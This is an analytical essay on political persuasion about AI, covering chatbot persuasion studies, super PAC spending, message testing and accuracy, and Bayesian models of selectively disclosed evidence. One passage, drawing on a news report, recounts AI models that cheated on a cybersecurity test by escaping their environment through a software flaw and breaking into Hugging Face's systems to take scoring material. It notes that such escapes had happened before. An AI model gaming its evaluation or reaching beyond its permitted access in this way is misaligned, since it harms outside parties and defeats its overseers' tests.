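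Testing contributed to this result as well. Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed the models to persuade by providing information because earlier experiments had found that strategy the most effective for changing attitudes. But testing can't account for much of the gap, since an AI given the same kind of instruction but limited to a human's typing speed was only as persuasive as the debaters. The faster AI was more persuasive because it fit many more arguments into a quarter of an hour.

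Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison with advertising in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

Most of the effect fades, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. They detected no effect on a new decision about donating. Hackenburg's earlier study found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, so the decline seems to continue well after most researchers stop measuring.

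People also have to be willing to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

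This shows how much of the effect in a survey experiment may depend on researchers having arranged for people to sit through an argument. It doesn't show that open persuasion works better than covert persuasion minute for minute, because the covert chatbot had to wait for its users to mention the subject. Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar point in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finding no sign in the outside world of the influence that laboratory results would lead one to expect. Someone worried about being manipulated over AI policy has more reason to be cautious about a long exchange with a chatbot arguing for one side than about a slogan that came top in a survey.

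### Did the midterm elections show whose messages worked?

Election results are a poor measure of how well this spending persuades voters. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that in the November 2026 midterms, cryptocurrency and AI super PACs won the races their candidates were going to win anyway, but most of their money in competitive races backed losers. White puts the two industries' total spending at $250 million.

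A committee can build an impressive record by mostly backing favourites. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that shares a spokesman with Leading the Future, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White counted 74 wins in the 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 wins in the 18 competitive races. Choosing by coin toss would give 9 wins in 18 on average. Fairshake could therefore have had almost the same success rate by choosing the same races, even if its advertisements had persuaded nobody.

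Defeats are just as hard to interpret. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, and he won. The advertisements may have had no effect, or they may have cut his lead by several points without closing it. Committees also tend to spend the most on races they might lose, which makes expensive advertising look less effective than it is.

The two AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First Action, opposed each other directly in the New York primary that Alex Bores lost. The result counts as a win for Leading the Future, but Bores had other rivals with their own campaigns, and we can't know whether he would have won without the networks' advertisements. A fair test would choose at random where to show the advertisements and compare the votes. Hewitt and colleagues note that an earlier review of field experiments found only one published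 trial of this kind on television advertisements for candidates, and it was too small to compare one advertisement with another.

Many of the networks' advertisements didn't mention AI, so even a perfect trial of them would often have failed to measure whether they changed views on AI. If a committee wins votes by praising a candidate's loyalty to Trump, those votes don't show what Texans think about federal AI law.

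## Does testing favour false or misleading claims?

Testing favours false claims that are more striking than the truth if audiences can't tell they are false, but it can remove those that audiences recognise as false. The best direct evidence concerns arguments made by AI models. Most of the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, although the method closest to message testing reduced accuracy by only about two points. In human campaigns, true but unrepresentative stories may be a bigger problem than false ones, because they would pass a fact-check.

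### When does the true message win?

Suppose a message's test score *S* has three parts:

S = aT + bA + e

Here *T* is 1 for a true message and 0 for a false one. *A* is the message's appeal, which is whatever makes people respond to it whether or not it is true, such as a sympathetic victim or a familiar villain. *e* is random error. The weight *a* measures how well the audience can tell truth from falsehood, and *b* measures how strongly it responds to appeal.

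False messages may have more appeal than true ones, since their writers are free to invent a better story. If they have *g* more on average, true messages will outscore false ones by an average of *a* − *bg*. Compared with picking at random, a campaign that runs its top scorer will run true messages more often if *a* is larger than *bg*, equally often if the two are equal, and less often if *a* is smaller. (This assumes that the scores of true and false messages follow bell curves of the same width.)

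In the examples below, a campaign has one true draft and one false draft and runs whichever scores higher. The weight *b* is 1, the true draft has an appeal of 4, and random error gives each score a standard deviation of 2. Without a test, the campaign would pick the true draft half the time.

| Situation | *a* | Appeal of false draft | Average scores (true, false) | Chance that the true draft wins |
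|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience notices falsehood, drafts equally appealing | 2 | 4 | 6, 4 | 76% |
| Audience can't tell, drafts equally appealing | 0 | 4 | 4, 4 | 50% |
| Audience can't tell, false draft more striking | 0 | 6 | 4, 6 | 24% |
| Audience notices falsehood, false draft much more striking | 2 | 7 | 6, 7 | 36% |

In the last row, people mark the false draft down, but it is so striking that it still wins nearly two times in three. A noisier test would bring every result closer to 50%. A campaign can avoid the problem by discarding its false drafts before testing.

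### What happened when researchers made AI more persuasive

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and his co-authors ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models. The researchers told the model to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation. Another AI model, with access to web search, scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations and classed 81% of them as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

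The researchers tried several ways of making the models more persuasive, and could therefore see what each did to accuracy.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o, −10 and −14 in two tests of GPT-4.5 |
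| Choosing the reply that a second model predicted would persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training the model to imitate earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to use made-up facts | −0.7 | −2.5 |

The persuasion figures in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The figure for facts and evidence is an average across all the models. The rows on choosing replies and imitating conversations cover open models that the researchers trained themselves.

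Choosing among replies is the method most like message testing. At each turn the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most, much as a campaign might test a dozen drafts and run the winner. This reduced accuracy slightly, while changing how the model wrote reduced it much more. If human campaigns are similar, picking the most persuasive of several drafts may reduce accuracy less than teaching writers what tends to win and having them produce more of it.

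False claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Telling a model to fabricate evidence didn't make it more persuasive, and conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The models persuaded people by making a lot of claims, and when they made more, a larger share were wrong. In the most persuasive conversations, the AI made 22 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Participants in those conversations therefore heard about three times as many accurate claims as average and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

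This resembles the third row of the first table, even though a single false claim was no more striking than a true one. Conversations packed with claims were more persuasive but less accurate, so choosing the most persuasive ones would have lowered accuracy. But among the models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so greater persuasiveness doesn't have to mean lower accuracy.

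The later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included human persuaders, suggest that audiences are poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". The feeling of having learnt a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. These results would put *a* close to zero in the model above. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though, and others were far less accurate.

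These results apply only partly to human campaigns. A chatbot can make 22 claims in one conversation, but a 30-second advertisement has room for a few at most. A campaign has time to check each claim it makes, and its opponents and journalists will be glad to expose a mistake, while the people talking to the chatbots heard from nobody on the other side. Human writers also often know when a line is exaggerated and can decide whether to keep it. The models in the first study date from early 2025 or before, so its accuracy figures may not describe newer ones. Campaign audiences probably also find it hard to spot errors, at least on subjects they know little about.

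### Three quarters of all jobs

An unsupported figure can get through message testing. In 2026, Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for Democrats, ended a report on AI and the cost of living with an "Example Transcript" that begins, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs." Blue Rose gave no source for the number. ITIF, a technology think tank, wrote that the figure "has no credible empirical basis" and that Blue Rose was "optimizing disinformation".

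The closest forecast comes from Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, who predicted that AI would be able to do 80% of all jobs within five years (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a later version, in which AI could do "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs" from about 2030. The two figures in that quotation differ, and both describe what AI could do rather than how many jobs employers will have cut by then. Khosla does expect most paid work to disappear eventually, but he predicts that the need to work will end around 2040.

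Other alarming forecasts are also milder than the script's. The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025) estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs, around 60% of the total, but over ten years. The staff got this figure by asking ChatGPT to go through government job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. The report also cites a warning by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

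Economists expect much smaller changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists, AI experts and other groups to forecast employment under different rates of AI progress. In the fastest scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average, according to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that, in this scenario, their median forecast was for the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 59% by 2030, and for unemployment to rise from 4% to 6%. These figures imply that the share of adults with a job would fall from about 60% to 55%. Eliminating three quarters of jobs without replacing them would reduce that share to 15%. Even the low end of the economists' range for the fastest scenario, reported in HCAMag's *A.I. could push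 10 million Americans out of the work force*, has 54.7% of adults still working or looking for work.

The economists forecast the net change in jobs, after counting new ones, so the number of existing jobs that disappear could be larger. They may also be badly wrong about how fast AI will spread. But the claim in the script is that somebody has projected a loss of 75% within five years, and none of these forecasters did.

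ITIF is therefore right about the number, but the evidence doesn't support its charge of disinformation, which usually means a deliberate falsehood. Nothing in the report shows that Blue Rose knew the figure was wrong. ITIF also says that Blue Rose measured how effectively "this false claim" moved voters. The report groups more than 1,000 videos by topic and shows how much they raised support for Democrats, but it gives no separate result for this script. Most of the script is about other things, including blame for large corporations and promises of a guaranteed new job, healthcare and housing, so a reader can't tell whether the 75% figure helped. Blue Rose could have found out by testing the same script with a defensible number. If that version had done as well, a campaign would have had no reason to use the exaggeration.

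ITIF has its own interest in the argument. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among those that gave it more than $10,000 in the past financial year. ITIF (2025) had defended large technology companies, calling their critics' understanding of them superficial "at best". In its response to Blue Rose, it argued that living standards can't rise without higher productivity, which it says will mean losing some jobs. A reader might reasonably suspect that ITIF would have criticised an exaggeration in AI's favour less fiercely. That suspicion has no bearing on the 75% figure, which anyone can compare with the published forecasts.

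The test gave the public little chance to correct the mistake. Blue Rose scored videos by support for Democrats, so a viewer who doubted the number but liked the promises would still have counted in the script's favour. Many viewers probably had no reason to doubt it. In one of the firm's polls, 67% distrusted leaders who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses, and 26% trusted them. People who expect bad news about jobs will find an inflated figure easier to believe than a reassuring one.

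### When the better evidence won

Testing can also lead a campaign to better evidence. In dial tests by Engagious, warnings from famous executives failed with conservatives. A new script then convinced listeners by describing a real incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company. The executives had given those warnings, so the old script's claim was also true, but the incident was better evidence.

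According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They found an unknown flaw in a service for downloading approved software, used it to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test. They then broke into its systems and took information that improved their scores. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited, and several experts told Booth that too few details were public to judge its severity.

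The story was true, but participants also compared it to *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so the dial tests can't show whether they responded to the quality of the evidence or to a good plot. A script could also be accurate and still mislead by leaving out how little immediate harm followed. However, the incident may be less unusual than it sounds. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of test environments before, and the company had shut down another system for the same reason. If so, a listener who concludes that such escapes are a recurring problem will be about right.

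### True stories and how common they are

A true story misleads when it makes a rare harm seem common. People judge how often something happens by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues cite this effect when they recommend stories such as that of Adam Raine's suicide. They write that the idea of a chatbot drawing a child towards suicide strikes "an emotional note of rare, shrill purity", which describes the story's appeal rather than the size of the risk.

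One death can't show how much danger chatbots add. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million teenagers use them and that 5 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. About 500 users would then die each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would probably have told a chatbot about their distress. To find the effect of chatbots, researchers would have to compare users with similar teenagers who didn't use them. The effect might be worse than the public cases suggest, since families don't always see the conversations. A single well-documented case can still show that a safeguard failed, which may be reason enough to fix it.

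Testing will probably favour stories about victims. In the experiment reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, such stories raised more concern than statistics did, so a campaign that used the more effective message would leave out the information people need to judge how worried to be.

Putting a statistic beside a story doesn't help if the statistic measures something else. *On the Razor's Edge*, a report by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, combined a survey of 10,000 people with cases such as that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old whose mother sued the company behind a chatbot over his suicide. According to *Spotting advocacy disguised as research* (2025), a column on journalism.co.uk, an editor nearly ran a story built on the report but dropped it during the final edit. The survey measured attitudes to AI, not how often chatbots harm children,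 but a hurried reader might feel that the 10,000 answers backed up the tragic cases. As the column notes, Seismic is open about using media campaigns to rally people, so the editor could have learnt the foundation's purpose from its description of itself.

### Do claims in favour of AI follow the same pattern?

People who argue for building AI quickly also make true statements that leave out the figure a listener needs. A theme of Build American AI's influencer campaign was that China is competing with the United States. That is true, but it doesn't show how much a particular safety law would slow American companies, or whether that delay would let China overtake them. Safety campaigners can use the theme as well. Engagious found that conservatives were especially worried about China getting control of advanced chips, and its safety script called for stronger export controls on them.

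The optimistic claims about jobs have better evidence than the 75% script, at least about the present. *AI and the Labor Market*, from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, reports "no evidence" that AI has reduced wages or net employment. Fortune (2026) gives this some support. It cites the Budget Lab at Yale, whose measures of AI's effect on work have stayed flat or within their historical range, and puts unemployment in March 2026 at 4.3%, roughly its level before the pandemic.

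But net employment can hold steady while one group loses jobs and another gains them, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite early studies suggesting that AI is already displacing entry-level workers. The institute also stresses that AI is creating blue-collar jobs, which may be true but does little to help a graduate who can't find office work. The lack of net losses so far is also weak evidence about the next five years if AI keeps improving quickly.

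Engagious's participants disbelieved the optimistic script's medical promises. Khosla's prediction that nearly all healthcare except procedures such as heart surgery will be "near free" would probably meet the same reaction. The participants' disbelief doesn't show that they can detect falsehood, because they also rejected the script's claim about AI tutors, which could well turn out to be true. They may have been sceptical of anything that sounded like a sales pitch.

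If industry groups test their medical claims, they will probably replace sweeping promises with stories about individual patients, for the same reason that safety groups tell stories about individual victims. An advertisement might truthfully describe a woman whose cancer an AI system spotted early. To judge the system, a viewer would also need to know how many scans it had read, how many cancers it had missed, and how many of the cancers it spotted would have been caught by a doctor anyway.

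## How much should a listener discount evidence chosen to persuade?

The right discount depends on how the advocate chose the evidence and how much there was to choose from. Three true facts offered in support of a claim can be strong evidence for it, almost no evidence, or even evidence against it, and a listener who knows only that an advocate presented them can't tell which.

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of 1:1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 3:1 mean 75%. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

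### Three towns out of ten

Suppose a campaigner claims that data centres push up household electricity bills, and ten towns have recently got a data centre. (All figures are invented.) Each town has a 60% chance of having seen its bills rise faster than the state average if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, in either case independently of the other towns. A listener starts from even odds on the claim, and the campaigner truthfully tells him about three towns where bills rose faster.

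If she picked the three towns before looking at their bills, and would have reported them whatever she found, each has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. The listener should now be 77% sure of the claim.

Suppose instead that she looked at all ten towns and would always show exactly three favourable ones if she could find them. The listener then learns only that at least three of the ten were favourable. The chance of that is 98.8% if the claim is true and 83.3% if it is false, so the ratio is 0.988/0.833, or about 1.19, and he should be 54% sure. He could have worked out beforehand that she had a 91% chance of finding three such towns, so he learns little from hearing about them. If she had found fewer than three and said nothing, he should have been only 7% sure.

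Finally, suppose she would have mentioned every favourable town, which means the seven she left out were unfavourable. Each of the three favourable towns multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each of the other seven divides them by 1.5, which leaves a ratio of 1/1.5⁴, or about 0.20. The listener should then be only 16% sure that she is right, even though her evidence is true.

The number of towns matters as much as how she chose them. This table gives the listener's final probability after he hears about three favourable towns.

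| Towns she could choose from | She shows three if she can find them | She shows every favourable town |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 77% |
| 5 | 68% | 60% |
| 6 | 64% | 50% |
| 10 | 54% | 16% |
| 20 | 50% | 0.3% |

A flat discount for advocacy would work badly here. A listener who counted any advocate's three towns as one and a half would always end up at 65%. With ten towns to choose from, that figure is too low if the advocate picked three blindly, too high if she looked for three favourable ones, and far too high if she listed every favourable town she had.

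### What else would the speaker have said?

LessWrong's glossary page *Filtered Evidence* defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time to illustrate the problem. A speaker flips the coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker would have reported those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8:1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker was reporting every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16:1 that the coin favours tails.

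The speaker might also have decided to mention those three flips only if all ten results together made a heads-biased coin more than 98% likely. That would take at least eight heads, so the same sentence would be close to proof of the bias. Yudkowsky concluded that listeners should update on the fact that a speaker following a particular rule said these words, because the strength of the evidence depends on the rule as well as the words.

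Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* describes two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever box's owner pays more. The arguer writes the conclusion at the bottom of a sheet, then fills the space above with signs that support it, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds. A curious inquirer first lists the signs on both boxes, then writes down a probability. The two sheets may look alike, but only the inquirer's conclusion depends on the signs, because the arguer chose a conclusion based on which owner bid more.

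A hired advocate's case still deserves some weight. The blue stamp is still evidence, as Yudkowsky says, and the arguer's success may be evidence too. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replied that making a convincing case takes some work, and usually more if the claim is false. In the ten-town example, a campaigner looking for three favourable towns will find them 99% of the time if she is right and 83% of the time if she is wrong, which gives the ratio of 1.19. With twenty towns, the difference almost disappears. So dkl9's point matters most for narrow questions with few relevant facts. On a question as broad as whether AI will be good for the economy, any competent advocate can find three true facts for either answer.

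A listener also learns something when an advocate stops. In a comment under his post, Yudkowsky wrote that a listener's confidence should rise with each point the arguer makes and then drop sharply at the word "Therefore", because no more points are coming. Suppose a campaigner is known to list every favourable town out of ten. When she has named three, the listener knows that there are at least three, and his confidence should be 54%. If she then stops, he knows that there are exactly three, and his confidence should fall to 16%. She needs to name at least six towns to leave him more confident than he was at the start.

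### Can a sceptical listener force everything out?

Under certain conditions, a listener can get all of an advocate's evidence by assuming the worst about whatever she leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague but can't lie. If he says the box contains at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A seller who says nothing can expect little or no money. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even if it is low.

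The same reasoning works for the ten towns. Suppose the listener counts every town the campaigner doesn't mention as unfavourable. She will then name every favourable town she has, since leaving one out would only make her case look weaker. He ends up with the right count as long as she doesn't lie, even if he can't trust her to be fair.

Grossman assumed that buyers can check statements at no cost, that communicating costs nothing, and that buyers know the seller is informed. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and acknowledged another assumption, that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Hardly anyone who hears a political campaign can do that, because the public doesn't know how many studies a group has read or commissioned.

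Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of information. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. The campaigner who shows three towns if she can find them is in the salesman's position. What a listener should infer from omissions therefore depends on the length of the message. A 30-second advertisement has room for about three towns, so a listener who hears three should end up near 54%. If a 100-page report on the same ten towns discusses only three, he should be much closer to 16%, because the report had plenty of room for the others.

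The result also depends on listeners being sceptical enough. In a laboratory experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders revealed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. They expected receivers to be more suspicious of anything they left out, but the receivers didn't become more suspicious. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which senders chose verifiable evidence from a larger pool. It confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. People therefore seem to respond to selection roughly as the theory predicts, but a real audience may put less pressure on advocates to disclose than Grossman's buyers would.

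Suspicion also hurts honest advocates. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) analyses a proposer who puts forward one policy out of many. The fact that he selected it can count against it, even when mutually beneficial policies are often available, and both sides may prefer a random choice. Similarly, if the campaigner's claim is true, she can persuade the listener slightly more by giving up control over which evidence she reports. If she picks three towns at random, he will end up 56% sure of her claim on average, compared with 54% if she hunts for three favourable towns.

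### Persuading a judge who knows the plan

A listener who discounts perfectly can still do what the advocate wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the outcome honestly, and the judge sees how the investigation works.

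With no investigation the judge would acquit everyone, and with a perfect one she would convict 30%. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. An incriminating result has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which turns the starting odds of guilt from 3:7 into exactly 1:1. That is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people, half of them innocent.

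The judge interprets the evidence correctly. When she convicts, she knows there is a 50% chance that the defendant is innocent. The prosecutor still gets twice as many convictions as a perfect investigation would produce. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, but she would have done equally well by ignoring him and acquitting everyone.

An advocacy group that designs a study or a poll can use the same trick. It can ask a question that will show majority support wherever voters want a bill, and also in many places where they don't. A legislator who knows this may still be right to vote for the bill after seeing the result, if the result makes it more likely than not that his voters want it. To judge their views more accurately, he would need answers to a different question, because adjusting the group's figures can't supply the missing information.

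The example relies on the prosecutor publicly committing to an investigation and to disclosing its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow give drug trials as a real case, since researchers have to register the design before they enrol anyone. They also prove that no other way of communicating with a rational listener would gain the prosecutor more. Campaigns mostly test and research in private, so they can't use this method in full. In another of their examples, a lobby group facing a rational politician does best to fund either a fully revealing study or none at all. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. If such studies benefit their sponsors, they suggest, the intended audience may not be fully rational, or the sponsors may be able to distort the results.

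Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, examined what happens when an advocate publishes one study but might secretly run more. The prosecutor gains nothing from more studies once the judge is willing to convict. But suppose a legislator can reject a bill, pass a weak version or pass a strong one. A group whose first study would get it the weak version has reason to run others and publish only those that would win the strong one. If the legislator doesn't know how many studies the group can afford and sees only the first, he may suspect that later ones went badly. The group can then end up worse off than if it had been unable to run more.

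This happens with medicines. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only about 41% of the clinical trials due to report results to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019 did so within the required year. They also show that the problem disappears if the listener knows the maximum number of extra studies, because the advocate can then run that many and publish them all. An AI company or a safety group could therefore make its research more believable by announcing in advance how many studies it will run.

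### What does message testing select?

Message testing selects arguments by how an audience reacts to them. Suppose the campaigner has found six favourable towns and uses a focus group to decide which three to mention. The listener should still end up at 54%, because all favourable towns are equally strong evidence in this example and the campaigner would have left out the unfavourable ones even without a focus group. The focus group changes the emotional effect of the examples, since the campaigner will probably choose the town with a pensioner who can't afford to heat her house over the one with the best billing records.

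Choosing arguments for their persuasiveness could make a listener's feeling of conviction much weaker evidence that a claim is true. Suppose an untested argument has a 50% chance of feeling convincing to a particular listener if its claim is true and a 25% chance if it is false. Feeling convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise his confidence in the claim from 50% to 67%. Now suppose a campaign writes ten such arguments and can tell which, if any, he will find convincing. At least one will convince him 99.9% of the time if the claim is true and 94.4% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.06, so feeling convinced should raise his confidence only from 50% to 51%.

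Real tests are too noisy to select nearly this well, so the feeling loses less of its value than in this calculation. It was also probably worth less than 2 to begin with, because a professional wrote the argument to be convincing.

Anything the listener can check, such as the bills in a town she names, keeps its value, though he still has to allow for the towns that she didn't mention. (Whether a complete check of an argument would make its source irrelevant is a separate question.)

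An advocate who tests her messages may have better evidence than she shows. Milgrom's salesman shows his strongest evidence, so whatever he holds back is weaker, but a campaign that selects for appeal may hold back stronger evidence because it is dull. Comparing bills in all ten towns with bills in similar towns without a data centre would inform the listener far more than three families' stories, but it would probably do worse in a dial test. A listener who finds an advertisement about AI's risks or benefits weak shouldn't assume that its backers have nothing better.

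Choosing different facts for different people may help them. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, modelled firms and political campaigns that use personal data to decide what to tell each person, and found that both the sender and the receiver can benefit. The effects depend on the amount of competition and on whether people are wary of the data collection. A parent would rather hear about chatbots and children than about export controls, and a campaign that has tested its messages on parents will know this. The tailoring that Weiss-Blatt objected to might therefore sometimes leave people better informed about what concerns them, but it can also give two neighbours quite different ideas of what the AI debate is about.

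### When do opponents supply what is missing?

An opponent has a motive to reveal whatever the advocate hides, and this can substitute for the listener's scepticism. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between advocates may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated and well informed, and isn't generally enough if he is neither. But he needs less of both if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the ten towns, a spokesman for the data centre industry would name every town where bills didn't rise faster than average. He and the campaigner would together cover all ten, so the listener would only have to count the towns on each side.

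This works less well when time is short. Suppose each side can name only three towns. Both will manage it in 82% of cases, whether or not the claim is true, and the listener should then stay at 50%. He learns something only if one side runs out. If the industry's spokesman can name only two towns, the other eight must favour the campaigner, and the listener should move to 92%. If each side could name five towns, he could always work out the full count. So an audience may learn nothing from a short debate with equal time, even though it can learn everything the two sides know from a longer one.

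Money creates a further problem if it buys one side more of the audience's attention. Suppose the campaigner can afford to name three towns and the industry only one, and both do so. A listener who understands the arrangement should end up at 54%. Someone who takes the four towns as a fair sample will see a lead of two and go to 69%. The more one side spends, the more the second listener will be misled. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models this kind of listener, who simply averages what two opposed owners of evidence reveal, and examines how to divide exposure between the two owners. The paper also cites experimental evidence that people only partly correct for selection, which would put most real listeners between 54% and 69%.

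Repetition can mislead people in the same way. Fifty showings of an advertisement about one town are still evidence about one town.

Opponents may also each have a reason to stay silent. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two companies that each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working well for each patient. Half the patients will always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can stay silent or let every patient find out whether its drug will work for them. If both reveal this, each sells to 34% of patients. If both stay silent, each sells to 25%. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its silent rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore does better by staying silent whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing.

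The outcome changes if each company can also publish the facts about its rival's drug, because each would gladly do so. Competition is therefore most useful when the two sides can investigate each other. This is fairly easy in politics, where anyone can read a rival's donor filings. But some facts are awkward for both sides. Leading the Future and Public First Action both take money from people or companies in the AI industry, so neither gains much by making that money the main issue in an election. Guardrails Alliance, which objects to both, has more reason to raise it.

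Yudkowsky says courts rely on the idea that it is easier to find two biased people than one unbiased one. He thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but many real questions have more. A debate between someone who expects AI to cause human extinction and someone who expects it to cure most diseases may never cover the possibility that it will do neither.

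Accusing an opponent of hiding evidence is a poor substitute for finding it. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi modelled two opposed parties who choose what to show a court. They then let one party question the other to suggest that relevant information was missing. Without suitable safeguards, this questioning made the court's decisions worse. A newspaper reader who hears that a campaign has suppressed its bad results should want to see at least one of them.

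### When the listener doesn't know how she chose

A listener usually doesn't know how an advocate chose the evidence, and examining it more closely may not help. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025), a study of selective reporting in science, shows that some kinds of selection can't be detected from the published results. In one example, a third of the reported results come from negative effects, but the results as a whole look exactly as they would if every true effect were positive and researchers had reported honestly.

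He can consider each way she might have chosen her evidence and ask how likely it was to produce what he heard. In the ten-town example, he might think three possibilities equally likely: she chose three towns blindly, she looked for three favourable ones, or she listed every favourable one. The table gives the chance, under each possibility, that he would hear about exactly three favourable towns and no others.

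| How she chose | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Three towns chosen blindly | 21.6% | 6.4% |
| Three favourable towns if she can find them | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Every favourable town | 4.2% | 21.5% |
| Average | 41.5% | 37.1% |

The ratio of the two averages is 1.12, so he should be 53% sure of the claim. Averaging the three likelihood ratios instead would wrongly make him 61% sure. A campaigner who goes looking for three favourable towns will nearly always find them, while the other two seldom end up with exactly three. Hearing about three should therefore make him more than three quarters sure that she went looking. More generally, a short and entirely one-sided list from an advocate is evidence of how she compiled it.

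Few people will do this calculation in everyday life. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested a rougher version, which is to ask how good a case a skilled advocate would make if the evidence were evenly balanced. If her actual case is about that good, the listener should keep his original view, and he should become more confident in her claim only if it is better. Three anecdotes from a national campaign with a research budget don't meet this standard, because such a campaign could find three for almost anything, but three examples from a field where only four exist would be impressive.

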